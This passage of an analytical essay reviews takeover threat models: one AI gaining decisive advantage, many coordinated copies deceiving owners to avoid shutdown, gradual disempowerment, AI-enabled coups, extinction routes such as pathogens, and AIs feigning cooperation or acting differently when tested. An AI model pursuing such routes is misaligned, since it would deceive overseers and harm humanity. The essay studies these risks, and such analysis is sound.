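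Weisiger considers cyberwar the likeliest field for a large AI advantage, but notes that armies can keep critical systems off any network, and that no AI could reliably cross that air gap. Such gaps can sometimes be crossed, as when the Stuxnet worm reached isolated machinery in Iran's nuclear programme, probably on USB drives that people carried in. Nuclear weapons are a stronger barrier. If a disarming strike missed a single missile, the attacker could lose a city, so Weisiger can hardly imagine a rational government attempting one.

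Even a decisive battlefield victory may not achieve its political aim, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger adds that people may resist harder if they suspect a message is AI propaganda. Evidence for this is thin so far, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Most of this argument assumes that the two sides have similar means and that the AI is not far above human level. Weisiger acknowledges the first assumption. He writes mainly about wars between advanced militaries, and says the Iraq War showed that forces unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. A superintelligence that had done decades of weapons research in a few years might defeat today's best armies the way the American army defeated Iraq's. It would first have to build the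 weapons, which takes time and factories, so his argument is strongest for the early years.

His political argument also depends on what the winner wants. The United States needed Afghans to accept a government, and was unwilling to fight without restraint to achieve that. An AI that needed nothing from the population would have less reason to care whether people resented it. Nuclear deterrence similarly depends on threatening something the enemy values, and an AI with copies in many countries might have no capital city to lose. This leaves open how an AI could get into such a position, but Weisiger's case applies much better to a country using AI than to an AI acting for itself.

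### Chess without a knight

Chess engines give a rough idea of how far a material advantage can make up for a lack of skill. In 2016, the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world. Komodo started each game with a small handicap, such as a missing pawn, and drew three games and won the fourth. In 2020, it played the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1.

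The usual formula for chess ratings predicts a player's average score from the rating difference D, counting a draw as half a point:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Komodo's rating was about 900 points above Smerdon's, which implies a score of over 99% with equal pieces, although ratings for engines and people aren't strictly comparable. By the traditional count, a knight is worth 3 of each side's 39 starting points of material, so a shortage of about 8% was enough to turn near-certain victory into a heavy defeat, though six games are a small sample. An AI that began with no money, weapons or allies would be much further behind than Komodo was.

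Komodo, however, was not designed to play with missing pieces. An ordinary engine looks for the move that works best against perfect replies. A player who is a knight down is probably lost against perfect replies, so the engine has little reason to steer towards positions that people find confusing. Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, later trained versions for games with missing pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. The missing knight mattered much less once the engine had learned to exploit human mistakes and its opponents had less time to avoid them.

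A chess player also can't add to her pieces or recruit her opponent's, whereas an AI could earn money and, like Cortés in Mexico, find allies. A shortage of resources would then matter most at the beginning, when human institutions would have the best chance of stopping the AI.

Research on Go supports another of Weisiger's points, that an AI which outperforms people on average may have blind spots that a determined opponent can find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research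 team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

Researchers have only partly repaired the flaw. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same people, tested three defences: training on positions built to show the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

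So a much weaker player can beat a superhuman one, at least when the stronger player is a narrow program that doesn't learn during a match. KataGo can lose to the same trick repeatedly, whereas a superintelligence would presumably notice after the first defeat. People found the flaw by using a second program that could play enormous numbers of games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, not by playing well themselves. A hostile AI would have strong reason to deny its opponents that kind of practice, but its developers could practice beforehand, while they still controlled a copy.

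## By what routes could AI take the decision out of human hands?

An AI that outperformed people in most contests of skill would still have to turn that advantage into lasting control. Writers describe four main ways humanity could lose its say over the future. A single AI system could overpower everyone else. A large population of AIs, none much cleverer than a person, could do the same by working together. People could hand over one function after another to AI until they no longer controlled anything important. Or a small group could use AI to seize power, leaving only a few people to decide humanity's fate.

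### One system pulls ahead

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarizes Bostrom's chapter for the online reading group. In his terms, a project whose capability is far enough beyond its rivals' has a "decisive strategic advantage", and if it used that advantage to become the world's highest authority, it would be a "singleton". In his historical examples, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next one.

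Whether a lead of that size would be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every D months, a project that is L months ahead is better by a factor of

$$R=2^{L/D}$$

A six-month lead would make an AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate how much the pace matters.

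Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that once AI systems do AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That belief needs a further assumption, because if the leader and a rival double at the same steady pace, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio grows only if doubling times keep getting shorter or the leader holds the others back.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a dissent for the reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology makes up for the group's small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same estimate, a team with $100 billion would have to become about 100 times as productive. Christiano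 agreed that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

One participant objected that a project could aim at a smaller target than the whole economy, such as the world's armed forces, or could steal what others produced. Christiano thought it more likely that states would confiscate a dominant firm's assets. He is probably right as long as states have stronger armies than the firm and know what it has.

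The reading group also discussed the years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. One participant thought the country could have used them to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with even odds of supremacy or destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

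Several states have nuclear weapons, so anyone who wanted to dominate them would have to neutralise those weapons first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such dominance a "strategic monopoly" and suggests that AI might achieve it by locating missile submarines or stopping a retaliatory strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts even by a superintelligence. It also cites the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived.

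Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless expect the first superintelligence to win, possibly by means that nobody has thought of. Slow progress, leaks and alert governments would all make such a win less likely. But an AI could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage, by launching an attack that also destroyed the AI itself.

### Strength in numbers

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI, perhaps around 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. The number of copies would be equal to 5% to 10% of the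 world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

The number is very uncertain. An AI that thinks at length before each answer uses more computing power, so the same computers could run fewer copies. But even a tenth as many would be a larger workforce than most countries have.

The AIs would also have to share an aim and act on it together, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. He compares them to a population that behaves well until it sees a real chance of overthrowing its government. People might see some warning signs but have little time to act on them. People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown, with help from human allies or by deceiving the computers' owners.

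Karnofsky argues that AI systems run by many different companies and governments won't keep each other in check if they are willing to cooperate against people. The evidence on whether they would cooperate is mixed. At Paglieri's simulated conference, some agents cheated and others reported the cheating, while in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a company by working together. Copies of one model seem more likely to cooperate than models with different makers and values, so people would be safer if no single model did most of the world's work.

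This route doesn't require rapid progress. Businesses would deploy the AIs because they were useful, and a slower build-up would mainly give people more time to test them.

### Handing over control bit by bit

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could also lose control through competition, without any attack. Firms whose managers insist on making decisions themselves fall behind firms that let AI make them. As AI speeds up an industry, people need still more of it to keep up. They gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching off the systems would destroy their livelihoods, much as switching off the power grid would now. Armies face the same pressure, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it.

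Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why people might be unable to reverse this by voting or spending differently. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that got its revenue and its army from machines would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Some oil-rich states already have a mild version of this problem, because rulers who don't depend on taxes can more easily ignore their citizens.

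A gradual handover requires AI that does nearly all important work better or more cheaply than people, and enough competition that anyone who holds back from using it loses out. It doesn't require superintelligence, secrecy or hostile AI. Laws could reserve certain decisions for humans, but a country that passed them might fear losing ground to one that didn't. Rivalry therefore makes a gradual handover more likely, even though it also makes domination by a single AI system harder. Slow progress would give legislators more time, but people could also come to depend on AI before anyone became alarmed.

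Capable, honest AIs could warn people that they were losing control and help them negotiate limits. That might be enough to keep people in control, although governments have often continued arms races despite understanding the dangers. The argument about disempowerment is also hard to test early, because each step towards it looks like ordinary automation.

### Coups with few accomplices

Seizing a state has always required many people to cooperate. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secretly built-in loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access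 to the most capable models.

A misaligned AI might ruin a coup that an obedient one would help succeed. So methods for making AI do exactly what its operators want would reduce the danger of an AI takeover but could make a coup easier. Bostrom distinguishes between the people who work on a project and the people who control it. This matters for coups because a company with thousands of staff may have only a handful of people who can give its AI orders.

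Fast AI progress would help coup plotters by giving them much better systems than the courts, the legislature and the regular army had. Rival AIs would help stop them, but only if other institutions in the same country controlled those AIs. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. These safeguards would have to exist before machines replaced most soldiers, because afterwards there might be nobody able to enforce them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime almost impossible to remove.

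Amadori and colleagues question whether a state that won an international AI race would remain stable at home. A government could therefore gain a decisive advantage over its foreign rivals and then lose it to a domestic faction.

### Power stations, chips and repairs

An AI that got rid of people too early would soon run out of electricity. Data centres depend on power stations, cooling equipment, spare parts and chip factories, all of which depend on people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, treats the ability to carry on without people as a basic requirement for an AI to cause extinction, because it would still have work to do after society had started to collapse.

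Nobody knows how long AI will depend on human industry. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a scenario in which an AI takes over robots, cripples humanity and then gradually rebuilds the infrastructure it needs over a period far longer than a human lifetime. This would succeed only if enough machines kept working through the first years. If robots and factories could copy themselves as fast as Forethought estimates, a robot economy might stop needing human help fairly quickly. Chips could be especially hard to replace. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan.

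An AI's dependence on human industry would protect people from extinction much better than from disempowerment, because the AI could keep the power on by paying, persuading or threatening people. It would also have reason to seem cooperative until robots could take over the work, so its good behaviour in the early years would not be very reassuring.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Vermeer led a team of three at RAND that studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They didn't consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction, which they defined as the death of every human.

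The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, of which there are more than 12,000. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

A pandemic seemed more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. A disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than 5,000. The team still judged that engineered pathogens could plausibly cause extinction, although an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

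Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. The team found that these could make the whole Earth uninhabitable if an AI got enough of them produced without being caught.

Vermeer thinks that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, win human help while hiding its plan, and be able to carry on without people. Vermeer also thinks somebody could build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

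The requirement of a goal seems too strict, because an AI that expanded its industry until the Earth was unliveable wouldn't have to want anyone dead. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant, without malice towards ants. The RAND team also looked only at known threats, and a superintelligence might find others. Even if its findings hold, a few hundred thousand survivors of a global catastrophe would have little control over their future.

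### Why a stronger AI might leave people alive

An AI that could take whatever it wanted might still do better by living off what people produce. The economist Henry Thompson develops this idea formally in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips, for example, and needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal.

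If people can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than letting it happen, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that would take less. Stealing everything would drive them away, so a patient AI leaves them enough to make them stay. In this case, people are better off with several rival AIs than with one.

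If they have nowhere to go, Thompson turns to the economist Mancur Olson's theory of why a ruler with a secure hold on a population taxes it instead of looting it. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything once, and T what it gains each year from a moderate tax. After looting, people have less reason to produce zinc, so the AI can take only s a year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's. Taxing is at least as good as looting if

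$$\frac{T}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ S+\frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

For example, with S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, the AI taxes people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient enough to do this, because it has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have suggested designing AI to care only about the short term as a safety measure, but he warns that this might lead it to loot instead.

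Even an AI with only one opportunity to rob people might choose to pay them instead. People could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until the AI paid them in advance, which would leave it almost nothing to steal. Thompson adapts this argument from research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

In his account, humanity suffers the worst outcome only if three conditions hold together:

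1. People cannot credibly punish the AI.
2. They cannot escape to a rival.
3. The AI is short-sighted.

However, people could avoid the worst outcome and still be completely disempowered. Thompson's model allows for an AI that enslaves people and keeps them alive and healthy only to protect its income.

The model also assumes that people produce something worth taking. Suppose that robots can make zinc too. After looting, the AI would earn R a year from the land, energy and metal that people used to occupy, instead of the s that impoverished people could produce. Replacing s with R in the formula gives

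$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{S-T}{S-R}$$

If R is 50 in the earlier example, which is more than the 40 a year from taxes, δ would have to be at least 1.2. Since δ is always below 1, the AI does better without people however patient it is. Patience now makes things worse for people, because an AI that cares more about the future gains more by replacing them.

Thompson argues that human work could remain valuable because of comparative advantage. An AI that was better than people at making zinc might still leave that work to them and use its computing power for something more important. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of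 feeding them. If an AI could build more computers and robots cheaply, people's work might likewise be worth less to it than the cost of supporting them.

Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay the AI to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to do so. But greater harm wouldn't give them anything the AI wanted.

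An AI might also attack people because it saw them as a threat. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people worry that an AI will overpower them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down, so both have a reason to strike first. In the harsher versions of Thompson's model, the AI is too strong for people to threaten it. A weaker AI might disarm people no matter how productive they were.

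His argument is therefore most convincing for the years when AI still depends on human industry. As robots improved, people would probably stop being economically useful to the AI at about the same time as they lost control of its power supply.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states won't wait to find out whether a rival can control its superintelligence. They have reason to disable the project either way, since it could endanger everyone if the rival loses control and leave other states at the rival's mercy if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would dare to seek dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals' responses could range from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks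 and, in the extreme, military strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already more or less in this standoff, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and still wouldn't protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. To make the standoff more stable, states could tell each other which actions would bring which responses, let each other see some of what happens in their data centres, and build them far from cities. States would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a voluntary pause, which they think would fail because nobody could verify it. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because they expect China would try to stop it.

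The main objection is that the threat may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably eliminate a rival's AI programme, and point out that the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop apparently harmless research. A government might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. But measuring AI progress is much harder than counting missiles, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late.

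MAIM also leaves less time than nuclear deterrence does. A submarine can retaliate after its country has been hit, but sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is too powerful to stop. If the dangerous stage of development lasted only a few weeks, other states would have to notice it, decide what to do and stop the project within that time. A government that feared missing its chance might attack a project that posed no such threat.

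A credible threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing far ahead, but it would do little to prevent a coup by people who already controlled a country's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to adopt AI weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, which might speed up the gradual handover of control.

Rendall and colleagues would rather avoid the race. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with other countries. They think a race would bring the familiar dangers of falling behind or starting a war, and would also make every competitor more likely to cut corners on safety and lose control of its own AI.

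## Can a weaker mind predict what a stronger one will do?

States would more easily agree on which AI projects to stop if they could tell in advance what each system would do. According to an old argument, they can't do this in detail, because anyone who could predict a smarter mind's every decision would be just as smart.

The argument began with a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent being, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, quotes Vinge's account of the letter. Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails once a story contains minds greater than the author's.

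An author can make a character seem smarter than herself by spending a month on a remark that the character makes in a second, and by making sure the character's plans work. But a month of thought won't give her an idea that is beyond her ability.

### Deep Blue and its programmers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument uses chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. Deep Blue's programmers were not champions. By building a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its every move.

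They still knew that Deep Blue would try to win and that it was good at winning. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent gets smarter, people become less sure of its individual actions but more sure of the outcome.

The difference between the two kinds of confidence can be enormous. The rating formula that predicted the Komodo games also gives the expected score of a player rated 1,000 points below an engine:

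$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{1000/400}}\approx 0.003$$

The player can expect about 0.3% of the points, so the result is nearly certain before the game starts. Now suppose that she tries to guess the engine's moves, and that each guess has a 40% chance of being right, whatever happened before. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is

$$0.4^{40}\approx 10^{-16}$$

or about one in ten thousand trillion.

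The 40% is an assumption, but even a much better guesser would usually fail. Someone who was right 90% of the time would have a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 moves right. To have an even chance, a guesser would need to be right about 98.3% of the time.

The player who is right 40% of the time can still expect to guess 16 of the 40 moves correctly. If a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, random guessing would get one or two right. So she can't predict the whole game, but she predicts individual moves far better than chance.

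Your probabilities for a chess program's next move don't determine who will win, even if they perfectly reflect what you believe. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both programs' next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. If you know nothing about chess and give 20 legal moves 5% each, RandomBlue is equally likely to make any of them.

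When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You expect Deep Blue to win because of what you believe about how it chooses its moves, and a list of probabilities leaves that out.

To predict what a stronger mind will achieve, a weaker one has to know its goal, just as a client has to know which side his lawyer is on. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares predicting that Kasparov will win a chess game to riding to the airport with a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but knows where the drive will end.

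### Noughts and crosses, chess and the real world

A more intelligent agent can still be predictable at some tasks. In noughts and crosses, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and people can learn to play perfectly. A superintelligence could at best draw against someone who knew the basic strategy. That person might not know which of several equally good squares it would choose, but none of them would let it win.

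Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't knock over the pieces.

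Whether people can contain a smarter agent depends largely on how rich the domain is. The Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* sets two conditions. The possible strategies must be too numerous and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and the known rules must not let people easily put firm limits on what could happen. Chess as a mathematical game meets only the first condition, because it is too large to search fully but its rules firmly limit what can happen, such as by never letting a rook move diagonally.

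Actual chess games meet both conditions. Yudkowsky points out in *Logical game* that a real player could bribe or drug her opponent, or rearrange the pieces while nobody was looking. Even noughts and crosses is no longer simple if the machine playing it can affect anything besides the board.

This has happened with a program that was not intelligent. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying and selecting them. The algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts the designers thought relevant.

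People can therefore fail to predict a system just because it searches where they didn't think to look, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A surprising action is weak evidence that the system is smarter than people. It also suggests that a superintelligence isn't safely confined to a simple game just because its designers think it is playing one.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, who compares lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, which a journal published in 2020, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof for a superintelligence runs as follows:

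1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. She is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which contradicts step 3.
5. So the supposition is false, and nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The supposition has to cover all the decisions, because matching a superintelligence on a few of them doesn't make anyone as smart. Most people can predict what it would answer if asked for two plus two. If D is the set of its decisions, the argument rules out

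$$\text{for every } d\in D,\ \text{a person can predict } d$$

and the opposite of this is only

$$\text{for at least one } d\in D,\ \text{no person can predict } d$$

So even if every step of the proof is sound, its conclusion would hold for a superintelligence whose decisions people could predict 999 times out of 1,000. The proof doesn't show which decision they would miss, or whether it would matter. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people's surprise will grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof.

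He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. The proof doesn't establish that impossibility, because safety requires knowing that every action will fall within some acceptable set, which may be much easier than knowing which action the AI will take. For example, a person who can't guess a chess program's next move can still be sure it will be legal if the software rejects illegal moves. Knowing that every action will be acceptable may also be impossible in the real world, but that needs a separate argument.

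### Ways around the proof

The weakest step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict the AI must be as smart as it is, because this assumes that the person works everything out alone and in time to act on it. If the AI writes out its reasoning before it acts, someone who reads that reasoning may be able to predict the action accurately without being smart enough to come up with it, just as a student can follow a proof she could never have found.

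People who read an AI's written reasoning would gain a good deal if they could stop the AI between the plan and the action. A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that the AI has done the hard part, and that its reasoning might be dishonest or too long to follow. This kind of prediction does depend on the AI's honesty, and it can't help anyone decide whether to build the AI, because the reasoning doesn't exist until the AI has been built and switched on.

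Time also limits prediction. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. In principle they could, because a program is a list of instructions that anyone can carry out. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations.

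A predictor who is slower than the machine can make all the same decisions without being as smart in any sense that includes speed, so it is logically possible for a weaker mind to predict a stronger one. But a prediction that arrives a thousand years after the event is useless, which is a good practical reason to expect unpredictability.

A weaker mind could also use a computer to predict what a stronger one will do. Arbital's claim that the creator of a superhuman chess program can't predict its moves applies only "without machine aid". A child with an identical copy of the program on her phone, running under identical conditions, could predict every move without understanding any of them. Similarly, developers could run a copy of an AI in a test environment, or ask a second AI what the first is likely to do.

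This breaks the proof as Yampolskiy states it, since a person with a copy of a superintelligence isn't herself a superintelligence. Machine help makes prediction much more feasible, but people have to find a way to trust the machines. If the second AI is as clever as the first, people can't check all its predictions by their own reasoning, and it may have goals of its own. A copy in a test environment also receives different inputs from the original, and may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Weaker helpers that people understand better would be easier to trust, but they might miss more.

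Many tasks don't require prediction, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. A computer can also check every step of a long formal proof, even if nobody foresaw how the proof would go. If people could check a superintelligence's proposals this way, they could reject the bad ones without predicting them.

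LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* gives the best reply to this. A person in the 10th century who wanted a cooler house could think of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. But she wouldn't have expected an air conditioner to work even if she had seen its exact blueprint, because she didn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a motor. An agent is strongly uncontainable if people wouldn't recognise some of its good strategies as good even after seeing them.

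People might miss a strategy's dangers for the same reason. Engineers who began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 understood air conditioners well, but chemists didn't realize until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. If a superintelligence proposed a strategy with a similarly hidden danger, a panel of human experts might approve it in good faith.

How often this would happen depends on how well people understand the domain. LessWrong gives chemistry as an example of a well-understood one, where even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reactions. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have often been surprised by the tricks that work on it. The comparison with the 10th century is also a little unfair to the checkers, because somebody could have explained pressure and temperature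 to her, or built the machine and let her feel the cold air. People could demand explanations and trials from an AI, although a trial wouldn't have helped with the ozone layer unless it lasted decades.

Finally, Yampolskiy's definition already contains part of his conclusion. He defines a superintelligence as smarter than any person, and he treats being able to make all the same decisions as being equally smart. If somebody predicted every decision of an impressive new AI, the proof would imply only that the AI wasn't a superintelligence. The proof can't establish whether a particular system is predictable, or whether superintelligence is possible.

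A conclusion that follows from a definition can still be useful, because people may not have noticed what they were asking for. A company that wants an AI to make better decisions than any of its staff is asking for some decisions the staff would not have made, so it can't expect them to foresee every decision unaided. This would be true even if some other method could predict what a superintelligence will do.

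### Predicting whether, not which

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the easier kind of prediction may be impossible. They accept that people need a method for predicting only whether an AI's results will fall within some target set, such as futures in which humanity survives, rather than every output. They call the search for such a method the prediction problem.

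One argument against such prediction concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action. It assumes that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will end before it has deliberated. Suppose someone found a fairly simple method for predicting whether an AI's deliberation would lead to harm. A sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to itself and learn the result in advance, which contradicts the assumption. So no such method can exist.

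Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, this argument doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than the person predicting it. But its main assumption is doubtful for the kind of prediction that safety requires. Someone deciding what to cook for guests may not know whether she will choose pasta or soup, but she already knows she won't choose poison. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would probably say that she can't be certain. That may be true, but engineers can't be certain that a bridge will stand either, so they work with very high probabilities.

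The argument also applies only to methods simpler than the AI itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that an observer who knew someone's brain in enough detail could in principle predict what she would choose for dinner, though the prediction would take far more computation than the choice did. An AI company might have enough computing power to do this for a few important decisions, but probably not for all of them. Other writers have tried to get a more rigorous result from theorems about what computers can't decide.

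The argument that the chess example is too comforting is more convincing. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written that goal into it. Developers train today's AI systems instead, and can't simply look up which goals the training produced. Without knowing a system's goals, they can't predict what it will bring about just from knowing that it is very capable.

### Bostrom's reply to Vinge

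Vinge's original claim was about more than chess moves. He wrote of an opaque wall across the future, beyond which things were unknowable. The economist Robin Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998, and 13 did.

In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom doubted that the future after superintelligence would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought people could list the values a superintelligence's creators might plausibly give it, and that the world would then settle into whatever state best satisfied the values that prevailed.

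None of these predictions requires anyone to foresee an individual decision, so the chess argument doesn't count against them, but they have other weaknesses. The expanding sphere prediction assumes that a superintelligence would want more space and resources, as agents with many different goals might. The prediction from values assumes that its makers succeed in giving it the values they choose. Some of the predictions are also too coarse to answer the question most people care about. For example, a sphere of machines could expand whether humanity was flourishing at its centre or no longer existed.

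In the email discussion that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison that superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. He pointed out that insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies treat a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and cockroaches thrive in houses without understanding anything about the people who live there.

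Finney's examples are mostly insects that have done well. A butterfly can't tell by instinct that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow or spray a new pesticide. Its simple model of people works until they do something the model doesn't cover, and that can wipe out a whole butterfly population. People can reason about unfamiliar dangers and butterflies can't, so people should do better at predicting a superintelligent AI, but they could fail in the same way.

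In that discussion, Vinge restated his view much more mildly than the image of an opaque wall suggests. He claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones, and added that he liked to speculate about them anyway. Hanson complained that this amounted to saying big changes would come with superhuman minds. The milder claim is much easier to defend, but it isn't a reason to stop making predictions.

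### When an AI designs a smarter AI

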